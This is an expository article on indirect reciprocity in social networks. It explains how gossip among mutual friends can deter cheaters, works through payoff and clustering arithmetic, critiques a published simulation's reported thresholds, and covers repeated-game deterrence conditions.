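# Indirect reciprocity on social networks: when gossip about cheaters sustains cooperation

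## What are the game, the network and the reputation?

Indirect reciprocity is the practice of helping people who have helped others and refusing help to people who have not. Biologists, economists and sociologists use it to explain why strangers cooperate even when they will probably never meet again. To treat you according to how you treated a third person, I have to know what you did, and unless I saw it, somebody has to tell me. Such news travels between acquaintances in a social network, so the pattern of ties in the network may determine whether cheaters are refused help.

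### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

In this field, cooperation means a costly action that benefits another individual, where the benefit b is larger than the cost c (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021, *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*). If everyone cooperates, everyone gains. The difficulty is that each person would gain more by taking the benefits without bearing the cost.

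Game theorists study cooperation through the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of the prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge.

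Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting. When both players cooperate, each gets the "reward" R. When both defect, each gets the "punishment" P. When only one defects, that player gets the "temptation" T and the other gets the "sucker's payoff" S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Many authors also require R to be at least the average of T and S, so that two players cannot gain by taking turns exploiting each other.

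Defection is the better choice against a cooperator, because T is greater than R, and against a defector, because P is greater than S. Two players who reason this way both defect and get P each, although both would prefer R. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing their choice alone.

Most work on reputation uses a simpler version, the donation game. One player, the donor, decides whether to pay c so that another player, the recipient, receives b. The standing example from here on is b = 3 and c = 1. If two players each have the chance to give to the other, the donation game becomes a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs to "you":

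| | Partner gives | Partner does not give |
|---|---|---|
| You give | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| You do not give | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

The payoffs follow the order a prisoner's dilemma requires, 3 > 2 > 0 > −1, and R is greater than 1, the average of T and S. Giving costs 1 whatever the partner does, which makes the arithmetic in later models much easier.

In many models, only one of the two players acts in each encounter. Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, draws a donor and a recipient at random from an infinite population, so no two players meet twice. A recipient who gets nothing cannot retaliate, then or later, so if donors still give, reputation must be the reason. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, train learning algorithms to play the game. They get a similar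 effect in a finite group by letting each player act as donor to every other player only once.

### What repetition changes

Players have no reason to cooperate in a single round, or in a longer game when both know in advance which round is the last. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Both can foresee this in the round before, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real people play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, except in the final few rounds.

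The argument fails, even for perfect reasoners, if they don't know which round will be the last. Let δ be the probability that the game continues for another round or, equivalently, the factor by which players discount the next round's payoff. Suppose both players follow a strategy called GRIM: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. With δ = 0.9, a player who keeps cooperating in the donation game can expect 2 + 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.81 + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. A player who defects at the start gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. With δ = 0.2, cooperating is worth only 2.5, so defecting is better. The two payoffs are equal at δ = 1/3, which is c/b.

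In comments on a draft of Flood's report, John Nash described the strategy and observed that it is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however high δ is. Neither gains by cooperating alone.

### Who repays the giver?

Under direct reciprocity, I help you depending on how you treated me, so any repayment of the donor's 1 comes from the recipient. Kin-based cooperation needs no repayment, because a gene that leads its carriers to help relatives can spread through the copies those relatives carry. *Evolution of Cooperation*, which combines the two ideas in one game, traces direct reciprocity to the biologist Robert Trivers and kin-based cooperation to W. D. Hamilton, who showed that selection favours helping a relative when the two are closely enough related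 for the benefit to outweigh what the helper gives up.

Kinship and direct reciprocity don't fully explain human cooperation. Most network studies find that kinship predicts who helps whom, according to *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, but people's cooperative networks are substantially broader than their families. Direct reciprocity works only if the same two people meet again.

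Under indirect reciprocity, the return for helping someone comes from someone else. In downstream reciprocity, I help you because you helped others, which Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, sum up as "I scratch your back and someone else will scratch mine". Upstream reciprocity, also called "pay it forward" or generalized reciprocity, means that I help you because someone helped me. *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity* gives the example of people who hold a door for whoever comes next.

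The two kinds fare very differently against cheaters, players who defect against partners who cooperate. Dubey and Chakraborty analyze a large population in which everyone meets everyone. A fraction h of the upstream players feel grateful at any moment and give to whomever they meet. Defectors receive these gifts as often as anyone else but never give any. An upstream player therefore earns h × c less than a defector per encounter, whatever the mix of the population. With c = 1 and h = 1/2 the gap is half a unit, and the upstream players die out, except for a few that random mutation keeps reintroducing. A downstream player who meets a known defector gives nothing and loses nothing. When Dubey and Chakraborty put both kinds on a network with defectors, the downstream players could help the upstream ones survive or crowd them out, depending on how players updated their strategies, experiences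 and reputations.

From here on, "indirect reciprocity" means the downstream kind, in which people help those who have helped others. It needs gossip, whereas the upstream kind, in which people who have received help go on to help someone else out of gratitude, requires no information about the recipient.

### Reputation and gossip

A player's reputation is what others believe about their past conduct. It is public if everyone holds the same belief about the player, and private if each person keeps their own view, so Ben may think well of Ada while Cleo does not. Gossip is passing on information about an absent third person. Observers use an assessment rule to judge whether an action was good or bad, and that judgment shapes the player's reputation. The simplest rule counts giving as good and refusing as bad, whoever the recipient was.

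In the simple model of Lin and colleagues, a donor looks up the recipient's record and decides how much to give. The recipient then sends a signal between 0 and 1 about the donor, which joins the donor's record for future partners to see. The donor gives something up now, and any return comes from people who were not present. In the standing example, a gift of cost 1 is worthwhile if it raises the probability that somebody later gives the donor 3 by more than 1/3.

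Their model leaves out distance. Every signal goes onto a record that the next partner can read, as on a website with seller ratings. In a village or an office, someone who has been cheated can tell only the people they know, so whether the warning reaches the cheater's next partner depends on who those people are.

### Nodes, ties and the clustering coefficient

A network consists of nodes, here people, and ties that join pairs of them. The terms below follow Newman's physics survey, *The structure and function of complex networks*. A person's degree k is the number of ties they have. The path length between two people is the smallest number of ties needed to get from one to the other.

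In a network of five people, Ada knows Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve. Ben and Cleo also know each other, and there are no other ties. Ada's degree is 4, Ben's and Cleo's are each 2, and Dan's and Eve's are each 1. The path length from Ben to Cleo is 1, and from Ben to Dan it is 2, through Ada. Of the ten possible pairs, five have path length 1 and five have path length 2, so the average path length is 1.5.

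A person's clustering coefficient χ is the share of pairs of their contacts who have a tie to each other. Ada has four contacts, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve, who form 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs. Only Ben and Cleo have a tie, so Ada's χ is 1/6, or about 0.17. If Dan and Eve also formed a tie, it would rise to 2/6, and if all six pairs had ties, it would be 1. For a person of degree k with m ties among their contacts, χ = 2m / (k(k − 1)).

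A network's χ is the average of its members' values. Ben's two contacts, Ada and Cleo, know each other, so his χ is 1, and so is Cleo's. Dan and Eve have only one contact each, so they have no pairs, and their χ is 0 by convention. The average is (1/6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 13/30, or about 0.43. Some authors instead pool all the pairs in the network before dividing, which gives 3/8 here, so two papers can report different clustering for the same network.

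Newman collected these measures for many real networks, among them the four below.

| Network | People | Average degree | Average path length | Average χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film actors who appeared together | 449,913 | 113.43 | 3.48 | 0.78 |
| Company directors on the same boards | 7,673 | 14.44 | 4.60 | 0.88 |
| Physicists who wrote papers together | 52,909 | 9.27 | 6.19 | 0.56 |
| Relationships among students | 573 | 1.66 | 16.01 | 0.001 |

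The chance that two of one physicist's co-authors have worked together is 0.56, compared with about 0.0002 if the physicists' ties were random. Part of this difference arises because a paper with three authors ties all three to one another, and the same is true of films and boards. The student network has almost no triangles. How clustered a social network looks therefore depends a good deal on which kind of tie the researcher counts.

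### Playing, talking and imitating

At least three networks matter for reputation: who plays whom, who talks to whom, and who imitates whom. One person can have different contacts in each. A shopkeeper may deal with fifty customers, who may or may not talk to each other, and probably picks up ways of doing business from other shopkeepers. The imitation network belongs mainly to evolutionary models, in which players copy the strategies of people who earn more than they do, and is absent from models in which players calculate their best reply.

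Takács and colleagues point out that these networks overlap only partly among real people, while most models assume that players imitate exactly the people they play with. The assumption has some basis, since gossip and favours often pass between the same friends, but it makes it hard to tell which kind of tie affects cooperation. In a model that merges all three networks, one more tie gives Ada another partner to help or exploit, another person who may hear about her, and another example to copy. If cooperation then rises, any of the three could be the cause. In some models, imitation among neighbours can sustain cooperation even without reputation, an effect called network reciprocity.

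The clustering that matters for gossip therefore depends on both who plays with whom and who talks to whom. It is the share of pairs among Ada's game partners who talk to each other. If Ada cheats Ben, he can warn Cleo, who also plays with Ada. Dan talks only to Ada, so he can't warn anyone else if she cheats him. He is two steps from Cleo, but the path between them runs through Ada.

*Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Righi and Takács, 2018) gives one reason to think it matters whether a player's partners know each other. When strategies competed in the prisoner's dilemma on simple networks, players who relied on information from closed triads, groups of three who all know one another, did better than players who used information from any source. Players who relied on direct reciprocity did better than both, as long as nothing limited their memory.

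Closed triangles, in which two of a person's contacts also know each other, bring a warning quickly to the people around a cheater, but they use ties that could have carried it further. Suppose everyone has four contacts. If Ada's four contacts all know one another, the five of them have no contacts outside the group, so news about Ada never leaves it. If none of them know one another and their circles do not otherwise overlap, each has three further contacts, so twelve more people are within two steps of Ada.

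## How do mutual friends expose a cheater?

Triangles of mutual friends keep a warning about a cheater local, but the warning only has to reach the people the cheater will meet next. In *Clustering drives cooperation on reputation networks, all else fixed*, David-Barrett (2023) measured how much triangles help by simulating cooperation on networks that differ in their triangles and in little else. All have the same number of players, and every player has the same number of ties. The paper illustrates, for scientists outside network theory, a result that he traces back about three decades. It also supports his wider argument, popularised in Scimex's *Is the modern world cooling down our hot goss?*, that smaller families and bigger cities make gossip less effective.

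### The game without gossip

The first version of the model has no network. There are ten players, and any two of them can meet. Each is either a cooperator or a cheater and stays that way to the end. The computer repeatedly picks two players at random, and they play one prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs to "you":

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1.6 |
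| You defect | 1.5 | 0 |

In *Clustering Drives Cooperation on Reputation Networks, All Else Fixed*, the preprint of the same paper, David-Barrett (2022) assumes that two cooperators produce one unit each. A cheater takes more than one unit but less than both, because part of the gain comes from working together and disappears when only one side works. The victim loses slightly more than the cheater gains, to allow for friction. Unlike in the donation game, what a player gives up by cooperating depends on the partner, and is 0.5 against a cooperator and 1.6 against a defector. He expects any other payoffs that create a cooperation dilemma to give the same qualitative results.

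Every player starts out believing that every other player cooperates. A cooperator cooperates with partners she believes to be cooperators and defects against the rest. A cheater always defects. After each meeting, both players update their belief about the other to match what the other just did. David-Barrett notes that a partner who has seen you cheat even once will never trust you again. This is true of the model's cheaters because they defect at every meeting, which confirms the partner's belief each time.

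A cheater can therefore exploit each partner only once. Suppose one of ten players cheats and the rest cooperate. After every pair has met once, the cheater has 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 and each cooperator has 8 × 1 − 1.6 = 6.4. After every pair has met twice, the cheater still has 13.5, because nobody cooperated with her the second time, while each cooperator has 16 − 1.6 = 14.4. The cooperators overtake her during the second round of meetings.

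The lower the crossing point, the fewer meetings a group needs to sustain cooperation. The computer picks pairs at random, so some pairs meet late. If x is the average number of meetings per pair, the chance that a given pair has met at all is about q = 1 − e^(−x). The cheater's expected payoff is 13.5q, and a cooperator's is 8x − 1.6q. The payoffs cross at an x of about 1.45, or about 13 meetings per player.

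### Asking friends

In the second version each player has four ties and meets only the people at the other end of them. Before choosing a move, a player consults her own experience and then her friends. Say Ben is about to meet Ada. If she defected when they last met, he treats her as a cheater. If not, he counts k̃, the number of his trusted friends who think that Ada is a cheater. A trusted friend is a contact whom Ben himself still believes to be a cooperator. He treats Ada as a cheater if

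k̃ / (k + 1) ≥ 0.5,

where k is his degree. The denominator makes sense as a jury made up of Ben and his friends, in which Ben, who has no complaint of his own, votes for Ada. If at least half of the jury is against her, he defects. This is ostracism, since Ben refuses Ada over something she did to other people.

Players meet only their own contacts, so only Ada's partners have a first-hand opinion of her. If Ben is one of them, he can hear about her from another partner only if he is tied to that partner too, which makes a closed triangle. The tie between Ben and Ada is then said to have support, meaning that they share at least one contact. But in *Realistic gossip in Trust Game on networks* (2025), a simulation of a game about trusting others with resources, cooperators suffered when gossip spread only through local contacts, because they could not tell who the defectors were.

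David-Barrett reports that cooperation needs fewer interactions in the second version than in the first, however many cheaters there are, and attributes this to information spreading faster. But the second version also cuts each player's partners from nine to four, so a cheater can collect at most 6 instead of 13.5, even if nobody gossips. Without gossip, the crossing point stays at about 1.47 meetings per tie but drops from 13 to about 6 meetings per player. If the comparison counts meetings per player, having fewer partners would by itself produce a large part of the improvement.

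### Fifty-nine networks

Comparing networks with one another avoids this problem because every player in them has the same number of partners. Ten players with four ties each can form exactly 59 different connected networks, a count also listed in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences under *Number of connected regular simple graphs of degree 4*. David-Barrett used all 59, so the result cannot depend on which networks he sampled.

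The clustering coefficient χ of the 59 networks runs from 0 to 70%. The ten players in each network have 60 pairs of contacts between them, and a triangle joins one pair for each of its three members, so each triangle adds 5 percentage points. The most clustered network therefore has 14 triangles. David-Barrett (2023), in *Unbiased Library of k-regular, n-sized, Connected, Small Graphs*, sorts them into twelve values of χ.

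For each network he placed one cheater at random, ran the game 1,000 times, and found the number of interactions above which cooperators earned more than the cheater. This threshold fell as χ rose, and was less than 1 when χ was above about 30%. He interprets this as gossip spreading so fast that cheating becomes a losing strategy "before the cheater meets every one of its connections". The preprint's supplement includes simulations with more than one cheater, in which the advantage of clustered networks shrinks as the number of cheaters grows.

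The pattern held when David-Barrett (2023), in *Collaboration Conundrum*, ran the same game on larger networks of 10 to 50 players, again with four ties each. There are 805,491 such networks with 15 players and more than 10^49 with 50, so he sampled up to 100 networks for each value of χ. His two methods of generating them produced networks with somewhat different average path lengths, but this should matter little because the gossip passes only between a cheater's own partners, not across the whole network.

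He also had players on the same networks try to agree on a compass direction. Neighbours met at random and both moved to the midpoint between their directions. Clustering slowed agreement because information about the rest of the group's direction took longer to spread between clusters. A group that has to coordinate as well as deter cheaters would therefore do best with an intermediate level of clustering, and the best level would depend on how much each task matters.

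### The two extreme networks

The most clustered of the 59 networks consists of two groups of five. In the first group, Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve all know one another, except Dan and Eve, who do not know each other. The second group is built the same way. Dan and Eve each have a tie to someone in the second group, so everyone has four ties. Five of the six pairs among Ada's four contacts know each other, so her χ is 5/6, as are Ben's and Cleo's. Dan and Eve each have a χ of 3/6, because each one's contact in the second group knows none of their other contacts. The average χ across the network is 0.7.

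Gentner, Heinrich and colleagues (2016) proved in *Large Values of the Clustering Coefficient* that a connected network in which everyone has k ties can have a clustering coefficient of at most 1 − 6/(k(k + 1)). For k = 4 the limit is 0.7, and this network is the only one with ten players that reaches it. Perfect clustering would cut each group of five off from everyone else.

Suppose that a single warning is enough to make a player refuse. Ben has ties to all of Ada's other partners, so if she cheats him first, he can warn them all and she gets nothing more from anyone. If she cheats Dan first, he can warn Ben and Cleo but not Eve. Eve still hears of it if Ben or Cleo passes on what Dan told them. If people repeat only what they have seen for themselves, Ada can cheat Eve too, but only if she reaches Eve before meeting Ben or Cleo. Either of them would see Ada defect and could then warn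 Eve first-hand. If people do pass on what they hear, Ada has only one victim, and so does each of the six players placed as she is in the network.

Dan's partners are Ada, Ben and Cleo, plus Fay from the second group, who knows none of the other three. He can cheat two people, Fay and one of the three. Four of the ten players are in Dan's position and the other six can cheat only one person each, so the average is (6 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 10 = 1.4 victims.

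At the other extreme, one of the networks with χ = 0 consists of two sets of five players. Each player has ties to four of the five players in the other set and to nobody in their own. A cheater's four partners all belong to the same set, so no two of them know each other and they can't warn one another. A cheater in any position can therefore exploit all four and collect 4 × 1.5 = 6, compared with an average of 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.1 in the clustered network.

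A cheater can cheat one person in each separate circle her partners fall into, so the number of circles limits how many victims she can have. Clustering is a good but imperfect guide to this number, and two networks with the same χ can differ in how well they contain a cheater. Dan's four partners have three ties among them but form two circles, because Fay has no tie to the other three. If the three ties ran in a chain from Ada to Ben to Cleo to Fay, Dan's χ would still be 3/6, but all his partners would be in one circle and he could cheat only one of them.

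### Three accusers or one?

The printed rule requires much more than a single warning. With k = 4, the condition is k̃/5 ≥ 0.5, so Ben needs at least three accusers. Ada is one of his four friends, so the other three must all be her partners too, and she must already have cheated each of them. Under the printed rule, gossip can therefore protect only the last partner a cheater has left.

Gossip often fails to protect even the last partner a cheater meets. In the most clustered network, Ben and Cleo each share three friends with Ada, but Dan and Eve share only two with her. Gossip protects someone from Ada only if the last partner she meets is Ben or Cleo, which happens half the time. It never protects anyone from Dan, who shares at most two friends with any partner. Six of the ten possible cheaters are in Ada's position, so gossip saves 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of a partner on average, and the cheater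 ends up with 3.7 victims instead of 4.

The same arithmetic as in the game without gossip gives the number of meetings per tie at which cooperators catch up with the cheater:

| Rule | Victims, χ = 0 | Victims, χ = 70% | Threshold per tie, χ = 0 | Threshold per tie, χ = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warning is enough | 4 | 1.4 | 1.47 | 0.47 |
| Three accusers, as printed | 4 | 3.7 | 1.47 | 1.39 |

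Under the printed rule, which requires three accusers, the threshold barely moves and stays well above 1. Even if gossip always saved the cheater's last partner, which is impossible in this kind of network, the threshold would be about 1.24. The printed rule therefore cannot produce the curve David-Barrett reports. Requiring only one warning does make the threshold fall steeply. By a rough calculation, it would drop below 1 at a χ of nearly 20%, lower than the reported 30%, so this may not be exactly the rule he simulated either.

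These figures count meetings per tie, whereas the paper defines its unit as the number of times an average player has played. A threshold below 1 is impossible in the paper's unit, even if gossip were perfect and the cheater could never exploit more than one person. One meeting per player means five meetings in the whole group of ten. After five random meetings, the cheater would have about a two in three chance of having found her victim, so her expected payoff would be about 1.01, compared with about 0.77 for the average cooperator. Cooperators would catch up only after about 1.6 meetings per player. David-Barrett's remark that the cheater has not yet met every connection also makes more sense if 1 means one meeting per tie.

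The most likely explanation is that the paper misdescribes its simulation. It makes at least one other mistake, stating that payoffs rise as cheaters become more numerous when its own graph shows them falling. But *Collaboration Conundrum* prints the same rule and the same per-player unit. David-Barrett published his code as a Mathematica notebook alongside the article, and running it would settle which rule and unit produced the curve. Until someone does, the direction of the result is more reliable than its numbers, because counting alone shows that more triangles leave a cheater fewer victims, as long as one or two warnings are enough to make people refuse.

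The difficulty also arises only when people have few ties. Someone with ten ties needs six accusers and can share up to nine friends with the cheater, so in a tight enough circle, gossip could protect the last four of the cheater's ten partners. The printed rule would work better for people with many contacts, though it would still let a cheater exploit more than half of them.

### Mistakes, punishment and the first cooperators

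Players in the model never make mistakes, but a single accidental defection would end mutual cooperation between two cooperators. Suppose Ben, a cooperator, accidentally defects against Cleo, another cooperator. Under the printed belief rule, Cleo expects a cheater at their next meeting and defects, while Ben, who last saw her cooperate, cooperates. Each has now seen the opposite of what they saw before, so they swap roles at the following meeting and keep alternating. Each time, one gets 1.5 and the other −1.6, which is worse on average than if both defected. If distrust were instead permanent, as David-Barrett describes it, the two would end up defecting against each other for good.

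Nobody lies, but players can still mislead each other, because beliefs record what someone did and not why. Suppose Ada cheats Ben and he refuses to cooperate with her at their next meeting. Ada now believes that Ben is a cheater. Cleo, who has not met Ada yet and has no complaint against her, may trust Ada and count her opinion of Ben as an accusation. Under the printed rule this does no harm when there is only one cheater, since Cleo would need two more accusers. If one warning were enough, Cleo might defect against Ben, who would then think badly of Cleo, and the distrust could spread to people who had only punished a cheater. Requiring fewer accusers protects more of a cheater's partners but also makes it easier to ruin an innocent person's reputation. The counts of victims above leave out such mistaken accusations.

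The model explains only how a group maintains cooperation that already exists, a limit David-Barrett states himself. In the first version of the game, with one cheater among ten players, cooperators come out ahead after about 1.45 meetings per pair. With five cheaters they need about 3.8. With eight, the two remaining cooperators have to meet each other about sixteen times to draw level with the cheaters. A single cooperator among nine cheaters loses 1.6 to each of them and never earns anything back, so she can't catch up however often the players meet. Gossip can't help her, because she has no honest friends to warn her.

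David-Barrett argues that above the threshold, learning or evolution would turn the whole group into cooperators, because cheaters earn less and each cheater who changes lowers the threshold further. The simulation doesn't include this change. Ada cheats because the computer made her a cheater, and she would keep cheating even if every partner refused her from the start. The threshold compares what the two types earn. Whether the prospect of being found out would stop someone who could choose depends on how much she cares about future meetings.

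## When does the threat of losing other partners deter cheating?

In the theory of repeated games, Ada decides whether to cheat by weighing what she saves by refusing a partner today against what she will lose later. Her loss depends on how many of her other partners hear about the refusal and refuse her too.

### One meeting at a time

Suppose Ada has k partners and in each period meets one of them at random. They play the donation game, in which each decides whether to give. As long as everyone gives, Ada earns b − c per period. If she refuses to give to one partner, Ben, while he gives to her, she saves c.

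If only Ben retaliates, by never giving to her again, Ada loses b − c in every later period in which she would have met him, which is one period in k. Weighted by δ, the later periods add up to δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay if the loss is at least as large as the saving, that is, if

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ kc/(b − c).

If all of Ada's partners learn of it at once and refuse her, she loses b − c in every later period, and k drops out:

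δ/(1 − δ) ≥ c/(b − c).

With b = 3, c = 1 and k = 4, instant gossip lowers the right-hand side from 2 to 1/2, and the required δ from 2/3 to 1/3. When δ is the probability of another period, δ/(1 − δ) is the number of further periods Ada can expect. She must therefore expect at least two further periods without gossip, but only half a period with instant gossip.

Most gossip falls between these extremes, because Ben can warn only the people he knows. On average, each of Ada's partners knows χ(k − 1) of her other partners, where χ is her clustering coefficient. An average of 1 + χ(k − 1) people, including the victim, then refuse her, so the k in the first condition becomes k/(1 + χ(k − 1)). With χ = 0.5, an average of 2.5 of her four partners refuse, the right-hand side is 0.8, and the required δ is about 0.44.

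### Whom would she cheat?

This last condition is necessary for cooperation but not sufficient. It uses the average number of shared friends, but Ada can choose to cheat a partner who shares few friends with her. She can then cheat the partners who haven't heard about it. Both possibilities matter even in the example with four partners and χ = 0.5. Three of the six possible ties among her partners then exist, and they can form only three patterns. We assume that victims warn their contacts at once and that the contacts do not pass the warning on.

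| Ties among Ada's partners | Partners lost by cheating the least connected one | Required δ |
|---|---|---|
| A chain: Ben–Cleo–Dan–Eve | 2 | 0.50 |
| A star: Cleo knows Ben, Dan and Eve | 2 | 0.54 |
| A triangle of Ben, Cleo and Dan, with Eve outside it | 1 | 0.67 |

None of the three arrangements reaches 0.44. In the chain, Ada loses both Ben and Cleo if she cheats Ben, so deterring her requires a δ of 0.5. Dan and Eve would not hear about it, but they know each other, so she would lose both by cheating either. At δ = 0.5 she gains nothing by cheating them too.

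In the star she does gain, because once she has cheated Ben and lost Cleo, neither Dan nor Eve can warn anyone who still trusts her. If she cheats either of them, she loses only that partner, so she cheats them both at the next opportunity. These expected gains make the first betrayal more attractive, and the required δ rises to 0.54.

The triangle does not protect Eve, whose tie to Ada is the only one of the four without support. Only Eve's own retaliation deters Ada from cheating her, so Ada's δ must be at least 2/3, as if there were no gossip. A δ of 0.4 is enough to keep Ada honest with the other three. If Ada's δ were 0.5, she would therefore treat Ben, Cleo and Dan honestly and cheat Eve.

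### Playing everyone at once

Gossip helped in these examples because Ada met her partners one at a time. If she instead plays all four in every period, her best way to cheat is to cheat them all at once, which saves her 4c. Each victim then retaliates without needing to hear from the others, and she loses 4(b − c) in every later period. The fours cancel, so cheating is deterred when δ/(1 − δ) ≥ c/(b − c), or δ ≥ 1/3. Gossip adds nothing because everyone she could be reported to already knows she cheated.

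Extra games make no difference to cooperation if the games are identical, their payoffs are simply added together and everyone sees every action. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the game theory, traces this result to a 1990 paper by Bernheim and Whinston about firms that compete in several markets. A network can affect cooperation only if at least one of those three conditions fails.

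Unequal stakes are one such failure. Suppose Ada plays Ben with b = 3 and c = 1, and Cleo with b = 3 and c = 2. Cooperation requires a δ of at least 1/3 with Ben alone and 2/3 with Cleo alone. If both partners refuse her after she cheats either one, her best deviation is to cheat both. She then saves 3 now and loses 3 in every later period, so δ = 1/2 is enough to sustain both ties. When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, the threat of also losing Ben keeps her from cheating Cleo.

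Partners whom she meets one by one are the other important case. Cheating then saves her only one c, while the punishment can grow with the number of partners who hear. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, derive a formula that joins the two cases. If π is the probability that a given pair meets in a period, cooperation without gossip needs

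δ > (T − R) / (T − P − (R − P)(1 − π)).

With T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and π = 1/4, this gives 2/3. With π = 1, when everyone plays everyone in every period, it gives 1/3, the same as with perfect gossip.

### How late can the news be?

In 1990 the sociologists Raub and Weesie compared "atomized" interactions, in which people know only how a partner treated them, with "perfectly embedded" ones, in which they learn immediately how the partner treats everyone. Rational players can sustain cooperation more easily when interactions are embedded, but it becomes harder as the news takes longer to arrive.

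In the example with four partners, even a short delay in gossip makes cheating much harder to deter. Suppose that all of Ada's partners hear about her first betrayal, but only after she has had one more meeting. With probability 3/4 that meeting is with somebody she has not yet cheated, and she gains another 3. Cheating is then worth 3 + 3 × (3/4)δ, compared with 2/(1 − δ) for honesty, so deterring her requires a δ of at least 0.52. The threshold rises to 0.59 if she has two more meetings before the news arrives, and to 0.67 if it never arrives. A delay of one meeting therefore removes more than half of the reduction in the required δ that immediate gossip would provide.

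Raub, Frey and Buskens (2014), in *Strategic Network Formation, Games on Networks, and Trust*, describe the 1990 model as probably the first game-theoretic treatment of network effects in a social dilemma. They also model who would pay for the network. In their model, a seller deals with two buyers in turn in every round. Suppose the seller earns 2 from an honest sale, 3 from a dishonest one and nothing if the buyer stays away. If the buyers can't share information about the seller, they can trust the seller only if the probability of another round is at least 1/3. If they can, 1/5 is enough. At a probability of 1/4, the seller makes no sales if the buyers can't share information and expects to earn 4/(1 − 1/4), or about 5.3, if they can. The seller would therefore pay up to that amount to let them do so.

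All these thresholds show when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but players may not reach it. When Corten and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory, informing players about everyone's conduct did not raise cooperation.

### Punishment among strangers

Cooperation may be possible even if people can't recognise one another and never talk. Wolitzky's survey describes how Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) proved this for a population that meets in random pairs. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who sees a defection defects against everyone from then on. If Ada cheats Ben, he defects against his next partner, who then does the same, and the defection spreads until it reaches Ada, in a process called contagion. The number of defectors can at most double each period, so contagion takes at least ten periods to reach a thousand people and twenty to reach a million.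 Because it spreads so fast, Ada doesn't have to be extraordinarily patient to be deterred, even in a large population.

The difficulty is that Ben, having been cheated, might prefer to keep cooperating for a while to delay a collapse that would hurt him too. Ellison's solution was to soften the punishment, for example by letting a public random signal restart cooperation from time to time, until a player who has seen no defection is exactly indifferent between cooperating and starting a wave of defection. A player who has already seen a defection then prefers to defect, since others are defecting anyway and there is less cooperation left to protect. The restarts also let cooperation survive occasional mistakes.

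This deterrence breaks down if a few players always defect. Sugaya and Wolitzky, in work that the survey covers, gave each player a small fixed probability of being such a player. With 1,000 players and a probability of 1%, there would be about ten. If Ada also always defected, there would be eleven instead of ten, and the rest of the population would hardly notice. She therefore has almost nothing to lose by always defecting, and neither does anyone else. In large enough populations of this kind, average payoffs are close to those of universal defection, however patient the players are.

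Recognising partners helps if the same people meet often. If they don't, the problem returns, because a player learns about only one other person at each meeting. Suppose there are 10,000 people and δ = 0.99, so that each player expects about a hundred more meetings, nearly all with different people. Cooperation in the presence of the permanent defectors fails when (1 − δ)N is large, and here it is 100. But if partners can tell each other, before they play, what they think of everyone else, then (1 − δ) log N has to be small instead, and here it is about 0.09. Gossip works because a player can hear about thousands of people in one conversation. Wolitzky concludes that the early results were too optimistic about how little information a large society needs.

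### Which networks make the threat strongest?

The structure of a fixed network matters mainly when players are moderately patient. Nava (2015), in *Repeated Games and Networks*, reports that theorists usually find it irrelevant when players are patient enough. For example, if Ada can treat each partner differently, each partner's own retaliation is enough to deter her from cheating when δ is close enough to 1.

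It is harder to show when she must treat all her partners alike, like a shop that charges every customer the same price, because punishing Ben would mean defecting against her honest partners too. Nava and Piccione (2011), in *Efficiency in Repeated Two-Action Games with Local Monitoring*, nevertheless found strategies that sustain full cooperation among patient players who know nothing about the network beyond their own contacts. In the version for infinitely patient players, each pair tallies the defections each owes the other. A player defects as long as she owes any partner a defection, and after any finite run of defections the whole network eventually returns to cooperation.

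For a fixed δ, the best structure depends on who can punish. In Wolitzky's model, each person's effort benefits everybody, but people see only what their contacts do. When Ada stops contributing, her contacts stop one period later, their contacts the period after that, and so on. Somebody at distance d therefore adds a weight of δ^d to the threat that keeps her contributing. In the earlier five-person network, in which Ada knows everyone and only Ben and Cleo also know each other, the weights at δ = 0.5 add up to 4 × 0.5 = 2 for Ada, 1.5 for Ben and 1.25 for Dan. Ada has the most to lose, so she can be relied on for the most effort. Triangles matter here only through their effect on distance. Nava cites a similar result by Kinateder, in whose model the viability of cooperation depends on the longest distance in the network and not on its clustering.

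When players deal only with their own contacts, news of cheating directly affects the cheater only if it reaches her other partners. For this setting, Nageeb Ali and David Miller showed in 2013 that if nobody can have more than d ties, no network does better than separate cliques, groups in which everyone knows everyone. This holds when players keep cooperating at the same level as long as nobody cheats.

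### Ties with support

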